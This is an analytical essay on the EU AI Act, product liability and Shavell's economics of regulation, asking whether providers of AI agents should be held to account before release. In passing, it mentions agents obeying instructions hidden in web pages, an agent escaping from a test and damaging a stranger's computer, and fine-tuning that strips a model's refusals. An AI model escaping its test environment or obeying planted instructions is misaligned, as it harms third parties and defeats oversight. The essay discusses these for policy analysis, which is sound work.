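# Holding providers of general-purpose AI agents to account before public release

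## AI agents, their providers and European product law

An AI agent is an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, for example by sending an email, running a program or paying a bill. Agents usually run on a general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many products. The main European Union law on both is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and which the EU amended in July 2026. The Act puts its heaviest duties on providers, roughly the companies that develop a model or a product and bring it to market under their own name. Whether those duties make a provider accountable for an agent before its public release depends on the line between models and systems, and on an older European way of regulating products that lawmakers copied for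 some AI but not the rest.

### Model, system and agent

A user tells a travel-booking agent that she has to be in Lisbon by Tuesday morning and wants to spend less than 400 euros. The agent is built around a language model, which cannot book anything alone because it only receives and produces text. The company that built the agent has therefore added software that provides a chat window, keeps a record of the conversation, and connects the model to a flight search, the user's calendar and a payment service. The model produces a plan and then a call to the flight search, written in a fixed format. The surrounding software recognises the call, runs the search and returns the results to the model as text. If the cheapest flight clashes with a meeting in the calendar, the model may produce another search call. Eventually it produces a call to the payment service, the software executes it, and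 money leaves the user's account. The company decided when it built the product whether the agent would ask her before paying.

Even this small example has all the features that *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses to distinguish agents from other AI systems. The agent splits a goal into steps, calls outside tools, carries out the steps in between without approval for each one, changes something in the world and adjusts its plan to the results. The paper treats tool use as the critical difference from a standalone language model. A bad answer in a chat window has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas the travel agent has already made the payment.

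In legal terms, the whole booking agent is an AI system, and the language model inside it is a component called a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". It defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality", its competence at a wide range of tasks and its capacity to be built into many downstream products. If the agent could also write code, sort invoices and answer letters, it would be a general-purpose AI system as well, meaning a system that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes.

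The AI Act does not define "agent". In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of its help desk for the Act, the European Commission says that agents are not a separate category of AI but that the definitions of AI system and general-purpose model cover them. The rules for both systems and models therefore apply to agents. Among the rules for systems, the Commission points to the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, the duty of transparency towards people who deal with an AI, and the stricter requirements for agents that count as high-risk. Under the rules for models, the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it a model with systemic risk, meaning a general-purpose model that the law treats as capable of large-scale harm. The law also presumes systemic risk if a model's training took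 more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Nannini and colleagues think the missing definition is deliberate, because the legislature described AI by what it does to avoid rewriting the law for every new architecture. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are less comfortable with the result. The EU adopted the Act before agents were widely used, and they argue that its drafters tacitly assumed that one can say at release where a system begins and ends, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides clearly among the people involved. All three assumptions are harder to sustain for an agent that picks its own sequence of actions on websites its maker has never seen. Both groups accept that the Act covers the travel agent, so their views do not really conflict, but they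 leave open how well rules written for more static products work on it.

### Provider, downstream provider and deployer

Three kinds of company may be involved when an AI agent makes a booking. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has somebody develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for money or for free. A downstream provider builds its own AI system on a model. The legal definition includes companies that build on their own model, but the term is mainly useful when the model comes from another company. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes.

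Suppose a developer in California trains the language model, a travel company in Madrid builds the booking agent on it, and an accounting firm in Lyon gives the agent to its staff. The developer is the provider of the model. The travel company is a downstream provider, and it is also the provider of the agent. The accounting firm is a deployer, but a person who uses the same product to book her own holiday is not. The Act applies to providers who bring models or systems to the EU market wherever their offices are, so the developer's location in California makes no difference. If the developer sells its own booking agent, it is the provider of both the model and the system, and it answers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems. The roles are less clear in some cases, such as when one company retrains another's model.

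Two further terms define when release occurs. "Placing on the market" means first making a model or system available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use in the EU, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use.

The distinction between model and system matters because the company that develops the model and the company that builds a system on it know different things. Suppose the travel agent pays a fraudulent website. The cause may lie in how the model handles deceptive text, which the developer is best placed to test, or in the travel company's decision to let the agent pay without asking. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that model providers generally have more expertise and resources, while companies further down the supply chain know the setting in which the agent works. They add that a model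 provider cannot fully foresee risks that arise only once someone connects its model to particular tools. The travel company depends on what the developer tells it about the model's limits. Each company can plausibly say that the other was in a better position to prevent the loss, so a law meant to establish accountability before release has to give each of them its own duty.

### How European product law works

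The EU settled such questions for most goods long before AI. Two acts from 2008, known together with later rules as the New Legislative Framework, provide the common pattern for laws on toys, machinery, medical devices and many other products. One of the two acts, Decision No 768/2008/EC, sets out a range of procedures for checking products, from which lawmakers choose one that suits the product.

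Under this pattern, manufacturers mostly assess their own products. According to the European Commission's guidance for manufacturers, a company that wants to sell an electrical appliance, for example, first works out which EU laws and technical standards apply. It tests the appliance against them and compiles technical documentation that would let someone else assess the result. It then signs a declaration of conformity, in which it takes sole responsibility for the product's compliance, and affixes the CE marking found on most European electronics. The company may sell the appliance only after completing these steps. At that point, no ministry or agency has approved the product, and often nobody outside the company has examined it.

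For riskier products, the maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess such products. The notified body typically examines the design and the maker's quality management and issues a certificate. The maker may not affix the CE marking without it. Conformity assessment is the general name for these procedures, whether the maker carries them out alone or with a notified body.

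Through market surveillance, public authorities inspect products already on sale, ask for the documentation, and order companies to correct, withdraw or recall products that do not comply. Self-declaration is tolerable largely because companies face this threat. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and that the Commission itself judged market surveillance "insufficient". Customs checks fell from 203 per million imports in 2022 to 82 in 2024 as the number of cheap parcels surged. When authorities examined toys and small electronics from four large online marketplaces in 2025, 55% broke at least one rule, and laboratory tests found 84% dangerous. The authorities chose these goods because they expected problems, so the percentages do not describe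 European shops in general, but they show how much can pass a system of declarations when few people check.

The numbers do not transfer directly to AI, because a limited set of large model developers should be easier to inspect than billions of parcels from countless sellers. Another weakness is more relevant. Ashton notes that the framework focuses on when a product first reaches the market, and that a 2022 Commission evaluation found this poorly suited to products that are later repaired or recycled. The problem is greater for an agent that its maker updates every few weeks. The Commission planned to propose a reform of the whole framework, called the European product act, in the third quarter of 2026.

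### Where the AI Act follows the scheme

The AI Act applies this pattern to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for use in one of the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include education and recruitment. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment and affix the CE marking, much as an appliance maker does. For some systems, the assessment must involve a notified body.

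The travel-booking agent is probably not high-risk, because booking flights is not a listed use. Nannini and colleagues stress that an agent's legal position depends less on its architecture than on where it works, what actions it takes and whose rights they affect. Nearly the same software would be high-risk if it were used to screen CVs. When a provider sells an agent as capable of almost anything, the classification depends on how the provider describes and limits the agent's intended purpose, which is a much less reassuring test.

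Gardhouse and colleagues recount that lawmakers added the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations, as a separate regime from the one for AI systems. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, Article 1 puts the rules for placing these models on the market under their own heading, apart from the requirements for high-risk systems. The definitions of conformity assessment and CE marking refer only to high-risk systems.

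A model provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also address the risk of large-scale harm. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider gives the technical documentation to the AI Office when the Office asks for it. The provider doesn't need a certificate from a notified body or approval from the Commission to release the model. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply.

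The travel agent's makers have legal duties at both layers, the model and the system, but they do not have to prove to any outside party before release that they have met those duties. The agent can therefore reach its first customer without any authority or notified body having examined either layer.

### What "accountable" means

Because of that distinction, accountability needs a more exact meaning than a general willingness to take responsibility. A provider is accountable for its agent to the extent that it has a duty, must show that it met that duty, and faces consequences if it did not.

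A legal duty, a requirement to demonstrate compliance and an authority with the power to act can each exist without the others. A developer that voluntarily publishes a safety policy and tests its models against it may do very careful work and make it public, but without a legal duty it can rewrite the policy when a competitor gets ahead. If a developer has a duty but doesn't have to demonstrate compliance, outsiders cannot tell whether it complies until something goes wrong. And requiring a company to file documents achieves little if the authority that receives them cannot act on them.

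The parts can also come at different times. The provider of a high-risk system will have to meet the requirements and show that it has done so before release, through the conformity assessment, while orders and fines mostly come afterwards. A model provider also has duties tied to release, but it may not have to show compliance until the AI Office requests it. Compensation for victims is separate and falls under the EU's product liability rules and the civil law of its member states. A court can award damages to a customer whose money the agent wasted, whether or not a regulator has examined the agent.

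### When the rules apply

The Act began to apply in stages, and in July 2026 the EU moved some of the later ones through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the AI Omnibus. The dates below matter most for agents.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems in the sensitive areas of Annex III |
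| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI systems in products covered by Annex I |

Providers of general-purpose models had duties under the Act for a full year before the AI Office could enforce them in August 2026. The European Commission announced the change in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which named AI agents among the products that rely on these models. The transparency rules took effect on the day enforcement began, so the travel agent must now tell its users that they are dealing with a machine.

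The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the sensitive areas and by 12 months for regulated products. The amending text, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts high-risk systems placed on the market before the relevant start date, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment agent that goes on sale to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

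## The case for holding providers to account before release

The postponement of the high-risk rules would matter little if the companies that make AI agents already had reason enough to be careful. They face lawsuits, lost customers and bad press when an agent goes wrong. Anyone who wants enforceable duties before release has to explain why that is not enough, and the explanation needs five premises:

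1. The provider knows and controls the agent's design better than anyone else.
2. Nobody can undo or compensate some of the harm that agents can do.
3. Liability after the harm gives the provider too little incentive to prevent it.
4. Tests and reviews before release can find enough of the risk.
5. A duty that nobody can enforce at the time of release changes little.

If all five premises are true, an authority should be able to hold a provider to its duties before the public can use the agent. Approval before sale is one way to do that, but the argument does not require it. The argument relies most on the premise about incentives, while the premise about finding risks in time has the least evidence.

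### What the provider knows

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, list what providers still control under the AI Act: the training data, the evaluation methods, the terms of access, and the logs of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Outsiders often cannot reproduce a provider's safety claims, because the provider lets them query the model but not look inside it, or restricts by contract what they may do. Even after release, a provider that hosts the agent itself can change the model or the permissions overnight for every customer.

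One objection is that the duties belong with deployers, because an agent's design does little damage until somebody uses the agent. Nannini and colleagues point out that much the same software can be high-risk in one job and not in another. No provider can test in advance how an agent will behave in thousands of companies with their own databases, staff and working practices. If a deployer gives an agent access to the firm's bank account and switches off the confirmation step, a check on the provider a year earlier would not have revealed the problem.

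But the provider decided that a deployer could switch off the confirmation step. The provider can also limit what the agent may do, test the careless set-ups it can foresee, and warn deployers about the ones that fail. Deployers are badly placed to do all of this themselves. In Burnat and Davidson's economic model, a company that has built its work around one supplier's AI monitors it less, since evidence of a fault is worth little to a customer who cannot credibly threaten to leave. The objection is therefore a poor reason to release providers from their duties, though it is a good reason to give deployers some as well.

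If the provider knows its agent best, it can also judge better than any official how much care the agent needs. In the economics of accidents, that is a reason to let the company decide and make it pay for whatever goes wrong. The provider's superior knowledge is therefore a reason to hold it responsible, but doesn't yet show that the responsibility should begin before release.

### Harm beyond repair

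If the travel agent pays a fraudulent website, somebody can refund the customer. But if an agent with access to a hospital's computers shuts down the wrong one, a patient could die, and if it publishes patients' records, no court order can make them secret again. The premise about irreparable harm is therefore true of some agents but false, or nearly so, of a great many others. It cannot justify the same duties for a holiday planner as for an agent that can break into other people's systems.

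Liability can deter companies from causing harm even when the harm is irreparable. Damages will not bring back someone killed by a badly designed ladder, but the prospect of paying them still gives the manufacturer a reason to build good ladders. Liability fails as a deterrent when the harm is so large, or so hard to trace, that the company will never pay for it.

### When skipping a precaution pays

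*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the standard analysis of that breakdown, compares liability and regulation by four criteria: whether officials or companies know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm they cause, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

Shavell gives the mathematics in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends an amount x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would cause harm h, the best choice for society is the x that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

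x + p(x) · h

Now suppose that liability is the company's only reason to be careful. It has assets y, and if it causes harm the probability that anyone sues is q. The company then minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a bankrupt company cannot pay more than it has. If a suit is certain and the assets cover the harm, the two expressions are identical and the company takes exactly as much care as society would want. Otherwise it takes less.

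Suppose a company has assets of €1 billion. Its new agent has a 1% chance of causing €50 billion of harm, and a €100 million precaution would remove the risk.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | €50 billion | €1 billion |
| Expected loss, at 1% | €500 million | €10 million |
| Cost of the precaution | €100 million | €100 million |
| Net result of taking it | €400 million gain | €90 million loss |

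A company that cared only about its own money would skip the precaution, and it would be calculating correctly.

The result depends on the company's wealth. If a suit is certain, the company breaks even on the precaution once its assets reach €10 billion, because 1% of that is the €100 million the precaution would cost. Bankruptcy is therefore a serious problem with a start-up that builds an agent on somebody else's model, and much less of one with the richest AI developers. For those developers, the argument has to rest on the chance of escaping a lawsuit. A company that could pay the full €50 billion would still skip the precaution if the probability of a suit were below 20%, which is plausible. Shavell's examples of harm that doesn't lead to a suit include harm that is hard to trace to its source, appears only after many years, or is so dispersed that no single victim finds it worthwhile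 to sue. An agent that leaks a little data about each of a million people would fit the last description.

The example leaves out two arguments for relying on liability. Legislators could require companies to hold insurance or a minimum of capital, as they do for drivers and for hauliers of hazardous waste. That would restore part of the incentive without any check on the product, but only up to the sum that insurers were willing to cover, and €50 billion would be a lot for them to cover. Reputation matters too, since a company that is sued may also lose customers, but it still cannot lose more than it is worth.

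None of this makes regulation the better tool in general. The regulator in Shavell's model knows how much harm companies could do on average but cannot tell one from another. It has to set a single standard, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. He illustrates the trade-off with parties who could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. A regulator working alone would do best to make each of them spend $86.12 on care. The comparison with liability depends on how much the parties own and how likely a suit is:

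| Assets | Chance of a suit | Better tool, if only one is used | Best required spending, if both are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

A strong threat of a suit pushes the more dangerous parties beyond the legal minimum, so the regulator can set that minimum lower. If the threat is weak, liability adds nothing and the minimum returns to $86.12. Even in the bottom row, the assets cover 60% of the worst accident, compared with 2% for the company with the €50 billion agent.

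Shavell thought that existing law roughly followed this pattern. If someone cuts down a tree in his garden and it hits a neighbour's garage, liability is enough, because he knows the risk, can probably pay and will certainly face a claim from the neighbour. Nuclear accidents, asbestos and drugs with harmful side effects differ in all three respects. General-purpose agents are hard to place because the same product may belong in either group, depending on the task.

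The model's weak point when applied to AI is information. The example assumes a risk of 1%, but nobody has such a figure for a real agent. Shavell extends the model to cases in which the regulator knows something about the danger that companies do not. If companies underestimate the risk, liability works even less well. If they overestimate it, they may take enough care, or more than enough, without regulation. An authority that depends on providers for its information will seldom know more about the danger than they do, although one that compares several companies' test results might learn things that none of them knows alone.

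### What European liability law offers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on compensation and applies to products released after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Victims must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Software counts as a product, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The maker of a defective component is also liable, which presumably covers the developer of a language model inside another company's agent.

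The European Parliament and Council also made defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company fails to do so, the court must presume the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, though the company may rebut either presumption. Duties before release therefore help people harmed afterwards, who can cite a breach as grounds for presuming a defect. For the same reason, postponing the rules for high-risk systems has probably weakened the claims of people harmed by those systems in the meantime.

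The directive does not cover many of the mistakes an agent is likely to make. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade press article, gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent. The directive would not change that, and the traveller whose agent paid a fraudulent website would have to rely on her contract or on national law.

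Two exemptions matter even more here. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so if an agent escapes from a test and damages a stranger's computer, the stranger may have no claim under the directive. A manufacturer is also not liable if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member states may remove this second exemption for particular kinds of product. They are not allowed to cap a company's liability, but a company with €1 billion still cannot pay €50 billion in damages.

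In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover fault-based claims under national law. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists its main tools: lighter proof requirements for claimants, a power for courts to request evidence from AI providers, and a presumption, under certain conditions, that the fault had caused the damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Poland, which then held the Council's presidency, had wanted to keep working on it, as the European Parliament's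 *AI liability directive* records. The formal withdrawal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

The withdrawn directive would have helped victims, but it could not have fixed the incentives in the worked example. Easier proof raises the chance of a successful suit but does not increase the company's assets. Even if the directive had doubled that chance from 50% to 100%, the company's expected saving from taking the €100 million precaution would have risen only from €5 million to €10 million.

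In October 2026 the Parliament argued about whether to bring such rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, answered that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Van Sparrentak's demand addresses a real gap, the exemption for products that never reach the market. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that some members of Parliament think neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. Kokalari's reply treats the AI Act as a substitute for liability,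 but in Shavell's model regulation and liability usually work best together. Regulation should be used alone only when companies are so poor, or lawsuits so unlikely, that liability adds nothing.

### How much tests can find

Enforceable duties before release are of little use if nobody can find the danger in time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

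Predicting sepsis is a narrow task with an answer that doctors can check. If a test could mislead that badly there, a test of an agent that chooses its own steps on unfamiliar websites might mislead more. Still, one product does not show how often such failures happen. The validation was also internal, and a trial in a few independent hospitals before general release might well have exposed the problem. The case therefore counts against letting companies evaluate their own products at least as much as against testing early.

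Tests can also mislead because of the tasks they use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) observe in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verifiable answers, on which AI has improved rapidly. When they gave agents open-ended research to do instead, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The easily verifiable tasks had made the agents look better at open-ended research than they were. A safety test built from such tasks could likewise make an agent look safer than it is.

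An agent's behaviour may also change after the test. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift, and they conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. Drift is therefore a reason for holding providers to account before release, as well as an objection to it. If a provider cannot say how its agent will behave next month, it is reasonable to ask why it is releasing the agent for high-risk work.

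The premise can hold even if tests find only a small part of the risk. Suppose the company in the example spends its €100 million on tests and on fixing the problems they reveal. The expected harm is €500 million, so the money is well spent if it prevents more than a fifth of that harm. Some important checks are also fairly simple, such as whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page or can spend money without asking. But a weak test might do more harm than no test if a deployer treats a pass as a guarantee and stops monitoring the agent.

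Checks before release cannot catch defects that nobody could have discovered, but the Product Liability Directive also exempts manufacturers from liability for such defects. The limits of testing are therefore not, on their own, a reason to rely on liability instead. The exemption applies only if the defect remained undiscoverable throughout the period in which the manufacturer controlled the product, so a provider that can still update its agent has a reason to keep looking for defects after release.

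### Duties without enforcement

Burnat and Davidson try to explain why harms keep recurring despite so much safety paperwork. In their model, a seller of AI chooses how open to be to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. Buyers insist on a certain level of openness before adopting the product. After a harm occurs, the regulator can punish the seller only if evidence exists, and the seller controls much of it. The seller's best strategy is to provide exactly the openness buyers require and to reduce harm only as far as the risk of punishment makes it worthwhile. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance.

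Burnat and Davidson's numerical example starts with a 60% chance of harm, which would be worth removing entirely from society's point of view. When buyers are locked in and there is no independent auditor, the seller reduces the chance to 37%. Making it easier for buyers to switch lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits eliminates it. Burnat and Davidson chose the values for convenience, so the percentages don't describe an actual market, but the ranking is informative. Independent evidence reduces the risk in a way that the seller's own documents cannot. They also cite research that found widespread partial compliance with the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House.

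This supports the claim that a duty needs an enforcer, but not the part of the premise about timing, because the regulator in the model acts only after harm has occurred. Shavell's analysis supports that part. A fine imposed after the €50 billion disaster would come out of the same €1 billion of assets as the damages, so it would deter no better than they do. A fine for skipping the precaution can be imposed while the company is still solvent. Skipping the precaution leaves the company €90 million better off, so a €300 million fine would deter it if the chance of discovery were above 30%.

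For that to work, the authority has to act before the accident, but not necessarily before the release, so the premise as usually worded is a little too strong. If an agent could do serious damage only after months of growing use, the authority has time to step in after release. It has to act before release if the agent could do serious damage on the first day, or if anybody can download the model, since no authority can recall the copies.

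### Cost, concentration and error

Checks before release cost money whether or not anything would have gone wrong. Shavell (2012) shows that liability for negligence has an advantage here, because a court examines a company's conduct only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to examine every company, careful or careless. Delay also does harm. Kapoor and colleagues mention the resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. While a safer product is delayed, people are harmed whom it would have protected, though they can't be identified. In the worked example, the precaution brings society a net €400 million. If the check held back an agent whose benefits over the same period were worth more than that, society would be better off taking the risk.

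Large companies can also spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and documentation over many more customers, and Burnat and Davidson cite work that finds that compliance costs can reinforce concentration. Even so, exempting small companies would remove prior duties where they are most necessary, because small companies have the fewest assets and, on Shavell's analysis, liability therefore restrains them least. Scaling the duties to the harm that a product could do makes more sense. The AI Act attempts this with its computing threshold for models with systemic risk, though the threshold is a crude measure of danger. Under scaled duties, a two-person company would have to prove much less to release a holiday planner than to release an agent for attacking computer networks. The expense would prevent some companies with dangerous products from ever starting, and supporters of prior duties should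 admit this drawback.

Regulators also make mistakes. In Shavell's model, even an honest and competent regulator sets the wrong standard for nearly every company, because it applies one standard to companies that differ. Real regulators may also be short of staff or too close to the industry. Wrongly approving an agent does further damage, since deployers may then trust the agent more than they would have otherwise.

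Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, reply that courts make mistakes too. If companies cannot predict when a court will punish them, some will stay out of useful activities. An authority that gathers information about risk in advance and uses it to set a standard can make the law more predictable and so encourage activity. They argue that a company that meets the standard should be free of liability in some situations and should pay less in others.

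That is a good answer to the charge that regulators err, but it has a drawback. Shavell wants liability to continue after a company has met the standard, because the threat of a suit makes the more dangerous companies do more than the minimum. European law takes the same approach. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company that has met the safety rules can still be liable, unless following the rules made the product defective. An AI provider in Europe therefore has duties before release but gets little of the legal certainty that Schwartzstein and Shleifer offer in return. This seems right for a young technology, since nobody yet knows whether the standards are any good, but companies have some reason to complain.

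### Resilience as an alternative

Kapoor and colleagues challenge the emphasis on providers. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, so their argument doesn't rest on doubts about its abilities. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, strictly checking one company does little to stop an attacker who can use another company's model, and society needs defences that work whichever model the attacker chooses. A bank that verifies large payments through a second channel is safer from every agent, including those whose makers take no account of the AI Act. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence and want it at the centre of policy. Another advantage of resilience is that nobody has to predict, before release, what an agent will do.

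They favour a broad range of defences, including making the models themselves safe, and accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time". They do not conclude that providers should be free of duties. Resilience takes years to build, and hospitals, banks and local councils would have to pay for much of it, rather than the company that created the risk. Defenders could also prepare better if a provider had to find out and report what its agent can do before public release.

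The strength of their challenge depends on the kind of harm. With deliberate misuse, an attacker who cannot get one agent will look for another, and if an equally good one is freely available, the €500 million benefit of the precaution in the worked example falls towards zero. But if a company's own agent accidentally deletes its customers' files or pays the wrong people, a safer design prevents that loss whatever other models are available.

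## Who counts as the provider, and when the duties begin

The AI Act can require a safer design only when there is a provider to hold responsible and a point at which the duties begin, usually first release on the EU market or first use in the EU. Companies have some influence over both. A developer can forbid certain uses in its terms of service or use its best agent only internally, and either choice may change who owes the duties or whether anyone owes them yet.

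Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the rules on models began to apply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the rules on models, and it will apply its own interpretation unless the Court rules otherwise.

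### A laboratory that sells its own agent

Under Recital 97 of the Act, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and releases the system, the model counts as placed on the market too. A laboratory that sells an agent built on its own model therefore has the duties for models as well as those for systems, even if customers never see the model. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, and much of the dispute over unreleased agents depends on this one.

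Who releases the model matters more than who programmed it. If a laboratory pays a contractor to train a model and releases it under its own name, the laboratory is the provider. It remains the provider if it uploads the model to someone else's online repository, and the repository's owner does not become one. When a consortium has a model developed, its coordinator is usually the provider.

Laboratories keep changing their models after release. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model, from the start of large-scale pre-training (the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities), as work on the same model. Fine-tuning or compressing the model does not create a new one. A laboratory therefore cannot avoid its duties by renaming an update, and it must keep its documentation current. But because an update does not count as a new "first" release, the law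 provides no natural point for checking the changed model.

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. Under the broad definition, updated versions of those models presumably also get the later deadline.

### A start-up that rents a model

Many start-ups don't have a copy of the model behind their agent. They pay for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to a laboratory's computers and receive the model's reply. The laboratory places the model on the market when it first offers this access in the EU. The start-up is the provider of the agent, but writing instructions for the model or connecting it to tools does not make the start-up a provider of the model.

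It is less clear who has modified the model when the start-up fine-tunes it through the laboratory's interface. The start-up chooses the training examples, but the laboratory holds the weights, the numbers in the model that training adjusts. The European Commission wants to decide case by case and says that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would often point to the laboratory.

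A start-up can also become the provider of a model without intending to. Suppose a Californian start-up builds its agent on a Californian laboratory's model, then begins to sell the agent in Europe, which brings the model onto the EU market. Normally the laboratory is the model's provider, even if it has no European customers of its own. But if the laboratory has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, including the use of its model in systems meant for the EU, the start-up is the provider instead. It would then have to document the model's training, even though it did not carry out that training and has never seen the data. The Commission wants every general-purpose model in use in the EU to comply with the Act, so a start-up in this position would probably have to switch to another model.

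### A company that retrains an open model

Anybody can download an open model and train it further. The European Commission decides when this makes a company the provider of a new model by measuring training compute, the number of computing operations that the training took.

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that many operations. This test has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even if its training took 10^24 operations.

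A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, fixed thresholds replace it:

| What the company knows about the original model | Compute above which it becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| Its training compute | One third of that figure |
| Only that it carries systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 |
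| Only that it is a general-purpose model without systemic risk | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 |

A company that retrains a model can become its provider only because it doesn't know how much computation the original training took. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10^24 operations, and a company in Warsaw uses 5 × 10^22 to teach the model to operate office software. That is less than 2% of the original, so the company does not become a provider of the model. If it could not find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^22, and the same retraining would make it a provider. Developers of open models without systemic risk may be exempt from giving documentation to companies that build on their models, so it is quite possible that the company would not have the figure.

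For ordinary models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it must document its changes and the new training data, while the original developer remains responsible for the rest. A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model crosses the threshold also takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

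The one-third rule is a poor test of danger, which depends little on compute. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the original effort. In principle, the European Commission asks whether a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and treats compute only as an indication. It could therefore pursue a company that had removed the safeguards using little compute. But the Commission's FAQ says that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that had relied on this would have a fair complaint if the Commission pursued it. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently large enough to meet the threshold and calls the rule mainly forward-looking.

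The Warsaw company is the provider of any agent it releases under its own name, whether or not it also counts as the provider of the model. For most companies that retrain a model, this will be their only provider role.

### A general agent put to high-risk work

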